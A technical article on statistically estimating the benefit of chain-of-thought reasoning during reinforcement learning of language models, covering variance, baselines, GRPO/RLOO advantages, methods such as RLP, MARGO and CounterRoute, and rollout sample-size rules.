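# Estimating the benefit of reasoning from finite samples in reinforcement learning, and optimising against the estimate

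## The benefit of reasoning as a quantity to be estimated

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train them to do this by reinforcement learning. The model responds to a question, then a program or a second model scores the response, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring responses more probable. Usually the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. Some newer methods reward the benefit of reasoning, which is how much better the answer is than one the same model would have given straight away. A response does not show what that other answer would have been, so training has to use an estimate of the benefit, usually based on a few samples.

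Write x for the prompt, z for the thought, a for the answer and r for the reward, which will mostly be 1 for success and 0 for failure. A rollout is one complete sampled response. Let μ_T(x) be the expected reward when the model reasons first (T for thinking) and μ_N(x) the expected reward of a direct answer, one with no thought before it. The reasoning benefit is the difference:

Δ(x) = μ_T(x) − μ_N(x)

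*Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity for factual questions. In this set-up, both modes share all of the model's parameters and differ only in the prompt template. The template for direct answers already contains an empty thinking block, so the model goes straight to its reply.

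The size of Δ depends heavily on the task. Wang and colleagues measured the open-weight model Qwen3-8B at 29.0% success without thinking and 76.0% with it on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, the same model went from 52.2% to 56.4%. Δ can also be negative. *SyntaxBench* (2026) compared the two modes on character-level tasks such as recognising palindromes, and Qwen3.6-27B scored higher without thinking when the prompt included one worked example. Gemma4-31B scored nearly the same in both modes.

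### Why one rollout cannot show the benefit

Statisticians knew of this problem long before language models existed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called it the fundamental problem of causal inference. The effect of a treatment on a unit is the difference between two outcomes, and nobody can observe both on the same unit. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. A test at the end measures her score under that programme, but not the score she would have had under the standard one. Holland's "statistical solution" is to estimate an average effect instead of the individual one, by giving some units one treatment and other units the other.

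A language model can be given the same prompt repeatedly with nothing carried over from earlier attempts, but each attempt is a random draw. A rollout that succeeds with reasoning might also have succeeded without it, and running the model once in each mode gives little information about the benefit of reasoning. Suppose direct answers to a prompt succeed 50% of the time and reasoned answers 60%, so that Δ = 0.10. One rollout of each gives a difference of +1 with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, −1 with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and 0 otherwise, so no single pair can give the true value of 0.10.

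On TriviaQA, Wang and colleagues report that thinking corrected 11.74% of Qwen3-8B's answers and turned another 7.50% from right to wrong, which they take as evidence that thinking can induce hallucination. Their case studies make that plausible for some of these answers. But with one prediction per mode, a question that both modes answer correctly half the time would go from right to wrong in a quarter of trials, even though its Δ is zero. The 7.50% therefore combines harm and chance in unknown proportions. The net gain of 4.24 percentage points is more reliable, because chance flips in the two directions cancel on average.

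### Where the randomness comes from

Reasoned rollouts can differ in the thought the model samples, the answer it samples after that thought, and the real-world outcome. In mathematics only the thought and the answer vary, because the correct solution is fixed. In forecasting or trading, the outcome also varies, so a sound answer can still receive a low reward. *Trade-R1* (2026), which trains models on market decisions, treats the observed return as a value justified by the reasoning plus normally distributed noise. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that when an event has a 50% chance of happening, a forecast other than 50% may receive a higher reward in training than a forecast of 50% if it is on the correct side. We call this randomness, which remains however good the reasoning is, outcome noise.

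The law of total variance splits the spread of the reward among these sources. *MMR1* (2025) applies it to right-or-wrong answers. If p(z) is the chance of success after thought z, the variance of r equals the variance of p(z) across thoughts plus the average of p(z)(1 − p(z)) within a thought. Adding the outcome gives one more layer:

Var(r) = Var[E(r | z)] + E[Var(E(r | z, a) | z)] + E[Var(r | z, a)]

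Here E is an average and the bar means "given". Two invented cases, both with a 60% success rate, show how differently the same total can divide. In the first, a mathematics problem, half the thoughts lead to the right answer 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. In the second, the model forecasts an event whose true chance is 70%. Half its thoughts lead it to answer "yes" 90% of the time and the other half 60% of the time.

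| Source of variance in the reward | Mathematics problem | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Which thought | 0.09 | 0.0036 |
| Which answer follows | 0.15 | 0.0264 |
| How the world turns out | 0 | 0.21 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Real proportions vary by task, though *Latent Thought Credit* (2026), which studied thoughts that are internal states rather than text, found more variance within a thought than between thoughts in all three settings it examined. The table also doesn't show that rollouts forecasting the same event all share one outcome. As the number of rollouts grows, their average reward therefore approaches 0.75 if the event happened and 0.25 if it did not, rather than 0.60, the model's expected success.

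An average benefit over a benchmark also depends on the chance selection of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "data noise" from the "prediction noise" of repeated answers to one question, and recommends comparing two systems on the same questions, which can remove much of the data noise. An estimate of Δ(x) at a single prompt has no data noise.

Scorer errors are a separate problem, since the problems described so far would remain even if the scorer were perfect. Wang and colleagues use the model Qwen3-32B to judge whether an answer agrees with a reference answer, because exact matching would reject correct factual answers that are spelled or phrased differently. Such a judge may consistently accept a certain type of wrong answer, in which case further rollouts repeat the error.

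### Bias, variance and the running example

The natural estimate of Δ(x) is the success rate over a sample of reasoned rollouts minus the success rate over a sample of direct ones. If the whole procedure were repeated many times, the estimate's bias would be its average error, and its variance would be its average squared distance from its own mean. The standard error is the square root of the variance and measures the typical size of a chance deviation. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

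Take the prompt with success rates of 50% and 60% again, and draw eight rollouts in each mode, all independent and all scored correctly. A single success-or-failure reward with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), averaging over eight divides this by eight, and the variances of two independent averages add up even when one average is subtracted from the other:

Var = 0.6 × 0.4 / 8 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 8 = 0.03 + 0.03125 = 0.06125

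The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.247, which is two and a half times the benefit being estimated. The estimate is unbiased, but no single estimate can equal the true benefit, because the difference between two proportions out of eight is always a multiple of 0.125 and the true benefit is not.

How often does it point the wrong way? Let X be the number of successes among the reasoned rollouts and Y the number among the direct ones. Both follow binomial distributions, so the chance of a tie is the sum, over k from 0 to 8, of P(X = k) × P(Y = k), and the chance of a wrong sign is the sum of P(X = k) × P(Y > k). Carried through, the sums give:

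| Result of eight against eight | Probability |
|---|---|
| Reasoning ahead (correct sign) | 56.3% |
| Tie | 18.2% |
| Direct answers ahead (wrong sign) | 25.5% |

When reasoning does help on a prompt, direct answers still score higher in the sample about a quarter of the time, and the two tie nearly a fifth of the time. Eight samples of each is more than training typically uses. Wang and colleagues draw a total of eight rollouts per prompt, six with thinking and two without, which would raise the standard error to 0.41 at these success rates.

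Error that is drawn independently for each estimate tends to cancel when an algorithm adds up many estimates. Over a thousand independent prompts like this one, the standard error of the average benefit falls to about 0.008. Bias does not cancel, however many rollouts are used. If the scorer wrongly accepts one in ten wrong answers in both modes, the measured success rates tend to 0.64 with reasoning and 0.55 without, so the apparent benefit tends to 0.09 instead of the true 0.10. If reasoning makes wrong answers more persuasive, so that the scorer makes this error only on reasoned answers, the apparent benefit tends to 0.14.

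### From rewards to updates

Training turns rewards into changes of the model through the policy gradient. In this vocabulary the model is a policy π, a probability distribution over responses y, where y stands for the thought and the answer together. Its expected reward is the sum over all responses of π(y | x) r(y). To increase it, one needs its gradient ∇ with respect to the model's parameters, and since ∇π = π ∇log π, that gradient is itself an average over the model's own responses:

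∇E[r] = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y | x) ]

So it is enough to sample some responses, multiply each one's reward by the direction in parameter space that would make that response more probable, and average the products. This estimate is unbiased but noisy.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces the noise without changing the expected gradient, as long as b does not depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from. This is because E[b ∇log π] = b ∇(sum of all probabilities) = b ∇1 = 0; *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives the proof token by token. The reduction can be large. Suppose a toy policy with one parameter θ gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ) = 0.6. The true gradient is p(1 − p) = 0.24. Without a baseline, a single sample gives an estimate of 0.4 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, with variance 0.0384. With a baseline of 0.6,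 the estimates are 0.16 and 0.36 respectively. The mean is still 0.24, but the variance falls to 0.0096, a quarter of what it was.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the standard algorithm, gets its baseline from a second network trained to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in that work) and uses their mean reward as the baseline. The group-relative advantage of rollout i, in a group of G, is r_i − r̄, where r̄ is the group's mean reward. In its original form, GRPO also divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) brought RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) to the training of language models from human feedback. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the mean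 reward of the others in its group.

At first sight GRPO breaks the rule about baselines, since r_i is part of r̄. The damage turns out to be trivial. Call the mean of the other G − 1 rewards b_i. Then r̄ = r_i/G + b_i(G − 1)/G, and subtracting this from r_i gives

r_i − r̄ = ((G − 1)/G) × (r_i − b_i)

Before any division by the standard deviation, the GRPO advantage is the RLOO advantage times a constant, which is 7/8 for any group of eight rollouts. If five of the eight succeed, for example, each successful rollout gets an advantage of 1 − 5/8 = 0.375 under GRPO and 1 − 4/7 ≈ 0.429 under RLOO. *LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) calls the GRPO baseline technically biased but, for this reason, not too problematic. A slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. Once both advantages are standardised, the constant cancels, and *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning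 of LLMs* (2025) proves that they are identical.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives questions unequal weight. A group with seven successes out of eight has a standard deviation of 0.33, against 0.50 for a group with four, so the first group's advantages get about one and a half times the weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions count for more than the stated objective warrants. Larger groups do not remove the bias, because the unequal weights come from the formula.

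Whether to accept some bias in exchange for less variance is partly an empirical matter. Ahmadian and colleagues varied this trade-off in PPO on models based on Llama-7B. Reward was highest in the unbiased, noisiest setting and fell steadily as they accepted more bias to reduce variance. They attribute this to the strong pretrained starting point, which keeps gradients fairly stable, and acknowledge that accepting more bias may work better in a highly random environment.

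When every rollout in the group contains a thought, the group mean estimates μ_T(x), and μ_N(x) is not estimated. The advantage therefore compares thoughts with one another and does not measure whether thinking was worthwhile. A thought whose rollout scores above the group mean gets a positive advantage even on a prompt where Δ is negative.

Two more terms help describe what happens when training optimises heavily against an estimate. A proxy reward is the score that training optimises, such as an estimated benefit or the output of a reward model (a model fitted to data to predict rewards). The true reward is the quantity that score stands for. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warn that a policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

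The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that drift. It is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over responses y from the trained policy π, where π₀ is the starting policy. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. Training commonly subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. A KL budget K is the largest divergence allowed.

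## Rewards that compare reasoning with a direct answer

Researchers had a formula for the benefit of thinking decades before language models wrote out their thoughts. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald considered an agent that can act at once or first carry out a computation, which may change its view of the best action. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the chosen action minus the cost of computing. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it as follows for a computation c and a belief state b:

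VOC(c, b) = E[ max E(U(a′) | b′) − max E(U(a) | b) ] − cost(c)

Here U is the utility of an action, b′ is the belief state after the computation, and each maximum is taken over the available actions. Suppose an agent considers two answers equally likely, and a calculation would leave it 90% sure of one of them. Calculating before it answers raises its chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.9, so the calculation is worth 0.4 minus the utility lost by doing it. The agent should perform the calculation if that number is positive.

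For an agent with well-calibrated beliefs, extra information cannot make its best choice worse on average, so the gain is never negative before subtracting any penalty for obtaining the information. A language model's reasoning benefit Δ(x) can be negative, because the model can reason its way to a mistake and usually bases its answer on that mistake.

### Rational Metareasoning

De Sabbata and colleagues turned this idea into a training reward. Write a* for the reference answer, the one that the training data give as correct. The reward of a thought z is

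R(z) = log π(a* | x, z) − log π(a* | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

Training samples only the thought, then computes both log-probabilities exactly by running the model over the known answer once with the thought and once without. Their difference measures the benefit of that particular thought on a logarithmic scale, rather than as a gain in success rate. Raising the answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.60 adds log 1.2, or 0.18 nats, to the reward, and so does raising it from 0.010 to 0.012. With γ = 0.1, the value in the experiments, ten extra tokens subtract one nat, so they must make the answer 2.7 times as probable to offset the penalty.

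For each question, the method samples four thoughts, discards those with rewards below the mean of the four, and fine-tunes the original model on the rest. De Sabbata and colleagues compared it with STaR, an earlier method that keeps the thoughts leading to a correct answer. On four sets of science, commonsense, arithmetic and logic questions, Llama-3.2-3B reached 50.1% accuracy with an average of 171 output tokens, compared with 47.4% and 223 tokens for STaR. Llama-3.1-8B reached 63.5% with 146 tokens, compared with 61.9% and 215 tokens for STaR. The confidence intervals overlap for accuracy but not for length, so the evidence for shorter outputs is stronger than the evidence for higher accuracy.

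The direct answer does not affect that result, however. The term log π(a* | x) does not depend on the thought, so it contributes the same amount to all four rewards and to their mean, and subtracting the mean removes it. The filter keeps the same thoughts whether the direct answer was nearly certain to be right or nearly certain to be wrong. Its selection depends only on how the thoughts compare with one another and on the length penalty.

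### RLP, step by step

Some months before Rational Metareasoning, *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) had models generate short thoughts throughout ordinary text. It rewarded a thought for making the following words more probable than the other thoughts sampled at the same place did on average. *RLP* (reinforcement learning pre-training; Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) added to this kind of training an explicit comparison with using no thought. It picks one random position in each document and proceeds as follows.

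1. The model reads the text x before that position and samples several thoughts, 16 in the main configuration, without seeing the next token.
2. For each thought, the same model computes the log-probability of the token a* that really comes next, given the text and the thought.
3. A second copy of the model computes the log-probability of a* from the text alone. After each training step this copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the current model, so it is a slow moving average of past versions.
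4. The reward is the difference, r(z) = log p(a* | x, z) − log p̄(a* | x), where p is the current model and p̄ the slow copy.

As in Rational Metareasoning, only the thought is random once the text is fixed, and both log-probabilities are exact. A thought that raises the probability of the next token from 0.2 to 0.3 gets a reward of log 1.5, about 0.41.

The proof that this reward measures something useful takes two lines. The cross-entropy CE(p*, q) of a predictor q is the average of −log q(a) over tokens a drawn from the true distribution p*, and ordinary pretraining minimises it. Fix the text and the thought, and average the reward over the next token:

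E[r(z)] = E[log p(a* | x, z)] − E[log p̄(a* | x)]
= CE(p*, p̄(· | x)) − CE(p*, p(· | x, z))

The expected reward is therefore the reduction in cross-entropy. Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, the slow copy gives each 0.5, and the model predicts the true probabilities after a thought. The thought earns +0.34 if the token is A and −0.51 if it is B. The average is 0.08, which equals the fall in cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.61. Even this perfect thought gets a negative reward 30% of the time, because the next token is partly random.

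The reduction is not entirely due to the thought, since the two predictors also have different parameters. Adding and subtracting the cross-entropy of the current model without a thought splits the expected reward in two:

E[r(z)] = [CE(p*, p̄(· | x)) − CE(p*, p(· | x))] + [CE(p*, p(· | x)) − CE(p*, p(· | x, z))]

The second bracket is the benefit of thinking. The first is how much the current model has improved over its slow copy, which would be there even if the thought were useless. The copy can lag far behind. In the experiments that ran for 200 steps, the starting parameters still made up 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, of the averaged copy at the end.

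The reported gains are large. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 30.3% on a set of mathematics and science benchmarks. Ordinary pretraining on a further billion tokens raised this to 30.9%, while RLP on the same tokens raised it to 36.0%. After all three versions went through the same supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with a verifier, they averaged 39.3% (base), 39.9% (ordinary pretraining) and 42.5% (RLP). Because RLP uses far more computation per token of text, Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran another comparison in which ordinary pretraining used 35 times as much data as RLP. Ordinary pretraining reached 38.0% and RLP reached 43.4%.

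RLP was also tested on the 12-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2. A checkpoint trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and then given 250 million tokens of RLP averaged 61.3%, compared with 42.8% for the version trained on 20 trillion tokens. After further training, the averages were 68.1% and 65.3%, which suggests that the usual later stages also teach much of what RLP had added. Before those stages, the RLP model scored lower on one set of competition problems, AMC23, with 57.2% compared with 70.6%.

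### Why the no-thought term cancels

RLP does not train on the reward itself. It computes a group-relative advantage over the G thoughts sampled at the same position:

A_i = (G/(G − 1)) × (r_i − r̄)

Write S_i for the log-probability of the true token after thought i, and B for its log-probability under the slow copy. Then r_i = S_i − B. Since B has no index i, the mean reward is r̄ = S̄ − B, and

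A_i = (G/(G − 1)) × (S_i − B − S̄ + B) = (G/(G − 1)) × (S_i − S̄)

The no-thought term drops out. The printed algorithm uses the reward nowhere else, and the slow copy has no other way to affect the loss, so replacing B with any fixed number would give the same updates.

In an example from the paper's appendix, four thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30, so all of them make the prediction worse than no thought at all. Their advantages are −0.33, −0.07, +0.07 and +0.33. If the slow copy's log-probability for the true token were lower by 2, the rewards would be 1.20, 1.40, 1.50 and 1.70. Every thought would then help a great deal, but the advantages would be the same.

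The algebra agrees with the rule about baselines. B does not depend on the thought, so subtracting it does not change the expected gradient. Subtracting B would reduce the noise if there were no group mean, but subtracting the group mean already does this.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues come close to the cancellation but do not mention it. In their appendix, they ask whether the method is wrong to reinforce the least bad of several harmful thoughts, and correctly answer that doing so still raises the expected reward. But they also credit the slow copy with preventing "artificial reward inflation". They test four averaging rates for the copy, which score 38.8%, 39.2%, 39.5% and 39.2% overall, and treat the third as a clear optimum. The printed update cannot depend on that rate, so either these differences of less than one point are chance variation between runs, or the code does something that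 the equations leave out. On its *RLP* project page, NVIDIA likewise says that the comparison "ensures meaningful credit assignment".

The benchmark gains are still evidence for rewarding thoughts by how much better they predict text than other thoughts do. They don't show that a comparison with not thinking helps, because that comparison has no effect in the published equations.

### Where the direct answer does change training

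A term shared by every thought's reward matters when some step compares the reward with a quantity that doesn't include the term, most simply a threshold. A rule that kept only thoughts with positive reward would discard all four thoughts in the first version of the example above and keep all four in the second. Rational Metareasoning would have depended on the direct answer if its filter had tested the reward instead of the advantage. Weighting prompts by their estimated benefit would also make the term matter, because the weights would differ from prompt to prompt.

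Another way is to put reasoned and direct answers into one group. Wang and colleagues do this in their mixed-mode advantage regularization (MARGO). If a share α of the rollouts reason, the expected group mean is αμ_T + (1 − α)μ_N, and before division by the standard deviation a reasoned rollout with reward r has the advantage

r − αμ_T − (1 − α)μ_N = (r − μ_T) + (1 − α)Δ

With six reasoned rollouts out of eight, α is 0.75. At Δ = 0.10, each reasoned rollout gains 0.025 and each direct one loses 0.075.

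The advantage still includes the benefit, but the benefit's effect on the model is less certain than it appears from the formula. In MARGO, the prompt template decides whether the model reasons, and the extra (1 − α)Δ is the same for every reasoned rollout on a prompt. Like a baseline, it therefore adds nothing to the expected gradient. It can still affect training through the division by the group's standard deviation and through clipping, which limits how far one update can move a probability.

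MARGO still did better than ordinary GRPO with thinking when both were trained on the same questions. Averaged over six factual benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 25.5% with MARGO and 23.3% with GRPO, while Qwen3-8B scored 29.6% and 27.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the direct answers serving as a reference, but their fixed-mode comparisons each trained only one mode, so practice in both modes could also explain some of the gain. The choice of questions also mattered, as they had selected ones on which the two modes clearly differed. Training Qwen3-4B on these questions raised its TriviaQA score from 46.1% to 49.1%, while training it on random questions left the score unchanged.

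The benefit has a direct effect when the model itself chooses whether to think. Jiao, Fetahu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterRoute*, make that choice the first token of the response. For some of the prompts, training forces four rollouts in each mode and computes

Δ̂ = (mean reward with thinking) − (mean reward without) − b

where b is a small margin in favour of the cheaper mode. The token that starts a thought receives the credit 4 tanh(Δ̂), and the token that skips it receives the opposite. The function tanh keeps the credit between −4 and 4. All later tokens learn only from comparisons within their own mode. With right-or-wrong rewards and b = 0.05, a tie between the modes gives thinking a credit of −0.20, and one extra success out of four gives it +0.79.

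The margin b strongly affects how often the model learns to think. When Jiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, the model chose to think on 99.8% of prompts at b = 0, 69.0% at b = 0.05 and 17.5% at b = 0.10. At b = 0.10, accuracy had dropped from 78.3% to 72.4%. A run that pooled the two modes' rewards when training the response tokens, as MARGO does, was five points less accurate than one that kept them in separate groups. This result may not hold for MARGO, which used different data and group sizes, but it is what one would expect if pooling mainly adds noise.

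The final 8B model, trained with a margin that shrank over time, averaged 79.1% over nine benchmarks. The original model scored 77.0% when it always thought, and used about twice as many tokens. Ordinary GRPO with thinking reached 78.3%, but its deficit comes from one instruction-following benchmark, IFBench. Without IFBench, GRPO leads by 83.8% to 83.1%. The saving in tokens is more general, and the model's choices of when to think mostly make sense. It nearly always thought on hard mathematics, where forced thinking raised the score by 36 points, and thought on a quarter of the questions in the commonsense test HellaSwag, where thinking lowered the score by 2.5 points. It also thought on every problem in GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, where the gain was under five points.

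*When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with a reference policy rather than with a direct answer. Before each pass through the data, the reference policy attempts every question several times. Its success rate on question i, multiplied by 0.9, gives α_i, which is unrelated to MARGO's α. Training subtracts α_i from the reward of every new rollout on that question. This subtraction would cancel if rewards were standardised among rollouts on the same question, but When2Think standardises them across different questions, so it still affects training. Leaving aside a bonus for short answers, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.19 on a question that the reference policy solves nine times in ten, and 0.91 on one that it solves once in ten.

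Subtracting α_i still only gives each question a baseline. The stored rate changes the objective through the bonus. A correct direct answer receives the full bonus, while a correct reasoned answer receives less of it the longer the answer is, and the bonus shrinks faster on easy questions. On the 2024 AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 56.0% of problems within three attempts, up from 46.0%, with 28% fewer tokens. It reasoned on every problem rather than answering directly. A variant trained without direct answers reached 57.3%, so Shim and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to length control and standardisation.

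### Binary, probability and log-probability rewards

If the no-thought term drops out of RLP and Rational Metareasoning, the remaining choice is how to score a thought against a reference answer. Three scores are in use, and the table applies them to the mathematics problem from the previous section, where half the thoughts lead to the right answer 90% of the time and the other half do so 30% of the time.

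| Reward | Sampled | Computed exactly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Thought and answer | Whether the answer matches a* | 0.60 |
| Probability | Thought | π(a* given x and z) | 0.60 |
| Log-probability | Thought | log π(a* given x and z) | −0.65 |

VeriFree, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the probability that a sampled answer would match the reference answer. This reward has the same average as the binary reward, provided that only one wording counts as correct. Computing the probability exactly removes the randomness of sampling an answer, which reduces the variance from 0.24 to 0.09 in this example.

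The log-probability reward estimates a different quantity, and its average lies below log 0.60 = −0.51. It also assigns credit very differently from the probability reward. A thought that raises the answer's probability from one in a million to one in a thousand gains 0.001 under the probability reward and 6.9 under the log-probability reward. For a long reference answer, such as a written proof, the probability is always tiny, so the probability reward gives almost no signal.

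Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. They used two sets of mathematics problems with short answers (MATH and DeepScaleR) and two sets with long ones (general instructions from Alpaca and proofs from NuminaMath). Every method in the table below used RLOO, with 32 rollouts per prompt and two runs per result. RLP's advantage is exactly the RLOO advantage of a log-probability reward, so the last column bears on RLP as well. One difference is that Kwiatkowski and colleagues also train the model directly to predict the reference answer after each thought, and RLP does not. These are their results for Qwen:

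| Test set and measure | Binary | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, most likely answer | 55.9% | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| MATH, sampled answer | 55.4% | 53.3% | 44.2% |
| MATH, perplexity | 8.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |
| DeepScaleR, most likely answer | 38.3% | 38.7% | 37.9% |
| DeepScaleR, sampled answer | 38.6% | 36.8% | 25.8% |
| DeepScaleR, perplexity | 34.9 | 15.3 | 1.8 |

The first measure takes the most likely token at every step, and the second samples tokens from the model's full distribution. Perplexity is low when the model gives the reference answer a high probability, and it rises sharply when the model is confidently wrong. The three rewards score nearly the same on the first measure. On the second, the log-probability models score 11 to 13 points below the binary ones, because they spread some probability over every plausible answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues emphasise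 the log-probability's good perplexity and recommend it as the one reward that worked everywhere. But μ_T, as defined here, is the success rate of sampled answers, and by that measure the log-probability is the worst of the three on both test sets.

The ranking changes for long answers. On the proofs, training Qwen with the probability reward did not improve its average log-probability per token, which was −1.184 before training and −1.186 after. Training with the log-probability reward raised it to −1.017. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the reference answer without reasoning first, produced the same value.

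### Why the thoughts became shorter

The two scores agree because the model had stopped reasoning before answering. Over training on proofs, Qwen's thoughts shrank from 226 tokens to 5 and Llama's from 474 to 9, including formatting tokens. On the general instructions, they ended at 14 to 17 tokens. On mathematics with short answers, the log-probability reward also shortened the thoughts at first, but they grew back. Binary and probability rewards did not cause this initial shortening.

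A reward can also involve a comparison with the direct answer without including an explicit term for it. A thought of five formatting tokens is effectively a direct answer. Once the model samples a few of these, they count towards the group mean against which longer thoughts are compared. If the model predicts the reference answer less well after the longer thoughts, training removes those thoughts.

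Kwiatkowski and colleagues investigated why the thoughts became shorter but found no complete explanation. In the untrained models, longer thoughts were associated with lower log-probabilities of the reference answer, which would explain why training initially favoured shorter thoughts. The pattern did not appear with probability rewards, where differences between tiny probabilities are almost negligible. Penalising short thoughts and regularising more strongly towards the original model both kept the thoughts long, but performance suffered. They also suspected that the models were not used to answering after a thought, so they first fine-tuned them on such answers. The length then remained stable, but the results only matched those of supervised fine-tuning.

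They offer two further hypotheses. The first is that long thoughts may take longer to train, because it is harder to tell which of their many tokens contributed to the reward. They point out that this would not explain why the dip on mathematics appears with only one of the two rewards, and that the penalty on short thoughts should have helped if it were true. The second is that a long answer gives the model room to reason internally as it writes and a short one does not, so only short answers need a written thought. They suggest testing this on answers of intermediate length, but have not done so. More training might also change the result. They note that Tang and colleagues trained about ten times longer with JEPO, a relative of the log-probability reward, and eventually did better than supervised fine-tuning on long answers.

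## How many samples a difference in success rates needs

CounterRoute bases its credit for thinking on four rollouts in each mode. On a prompt with success rates of 60% with thinking and 50% without, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.35, three and a half times the true benefit of 0.10. Measuring the benefit on one prompt takes hundreds of rollouts in each mode, but a training update can use far fewer.

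### The variance of a difference and the best split

The earlier calculation for eight rollouts against eight extends to any numbers. A reward of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so its variance E[r²] − E[r]² is μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ). With n_T reasoned rollouts and n_N direct ones, all independent, the estimated benefit Δ̂ therefore has variance

Var(Δ̂) = μ_T(1 − μ_T)/n_T + μ_N(1 − μ_N)/n_N

Each numerator is largest at a success rate of 50% and vanishes at 0% and 100%, so extra rollouts help most in the mode with the less predictable result. Write σ_T² and σ_N² for the numerators. One more reasoned rollout lowers the variance by about σ_T²/n_T², and one more direct rollout lowers it by about σ_N²/n_N². For a fixed total n, the best split makes these two gains equal:

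n_T / n_N = σ_T / σ_N, which gives Var(Δ̂) = (σ_T + σ_N)²/n

*How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) derives the same rule for dividing rollouts among prompts, with σ standing for the noise in each prompt's gradient.

In the running example the ratio is 0.49/0.50, so an even split is almost exactly right. If reasoning succeeded 98% of the time and direct answers 50%, the best split of sixteen rollouts would be four reasoned and twelve direct, with a standard error of 0.16 instead of the 0.18 from an even split. Direct answers also take less compute. If a reasoned rollout takes c times as much compute as a direct one, the best ratio of reasoned to direct rollouts becomes σ_T/(σ_N√c). With equal variances and c = 16, that means four direct rollouts for each reasoned one. MARGO instead uses six reasoned rollouts and two direct ones, but it also needs the reasoned rollouts to train the reasoning.

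### Two sample-size rules

A test at the 5% level declares a benefit real if the estimate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when the true benefit is zero. The power of the test is the probability that it detects a benefit that does exist. A normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean 20% of the time, so 80% power requires the true benefit to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With n rollouts in each mode, this means

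n = 2.80² × [μ_T(1 − μ_T) + μ_N(1 − μ_N)] / Δ² = 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01 ≈ 385

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models, with an extra term for data noise, which a single prompt does not have. Since n is proportional to 1/Δ², detecting a benefit half as large (55% against 50%) would take about 1,560 rollouts in each mode. With eight rollouts in each mode, the chance of detecting the benefit of 0.10 is about 6%.

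The second rule uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs no normal approximation, only a known range for each observation. Pair every reasoned rollout with a direct one. The difference in reward within a pair lies between −1 and 1, and for the average of n independent pairs the inequality gives

P(|Δ̂ − Δ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/2)

For the right-hand side to be at most δ, the acceptable probability of failure, we need n ≥ 2 ln(2/δ)/ε². An error under 0.10 with 95% confidence therefore requires 738 pairs, or 738 rollouts in each mode.

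The two rules set different requirements as well as using different mathematics. Here they are alongside two intermediate cases:

| Requirement | Method | Rollouts in each mode |
|---|---|---|
| Error under 0.10, 95% confidence | Normal approximation | 189 |
| Detect a benefit of 0.10, 80% power, 5% level | Normal approximation | 385 |
| Error under 0.10, 95% confidence | Hoeffding, independent modes | 369 |
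| Error under 0.10, 95% confidence | Hoeffding, pairs with any dependence | 738 |

Requiring 80% power raises the normal approximation's figure from 189 to 385. Without that requirement, Hoeffding's inequality gives 369 rather than 189 because it has to hold for every distribution with the same range. It therefore assumes the largest possible variance and allows for 2.72 standard errors instead of 1.96. The figure doubles to 738 if the two rollouts in a pair might tend to have opposite results. Ordinary training samples the two modes independently, so the figure of 369 applies.

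### Estimating many benefits at once

A failure probability of 5% applies to one prompt. With 1,000 prompts, as many as 50 estimates on average could miss by more than 0.10. To make all m estimates accurate at once, one can use the union bound: the probability that at least one of several failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. Allowing each estimate a failure probability of δ/m keeps that sum at δ, and the rule becomes

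n ≥ 2 ln(2m/δ)/ε²

*Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) uses the same step to extend an error bound from one prompt to a whole set of prompts. The m quantities can also be candidate thoughts for one prompt, and they need not be independent.

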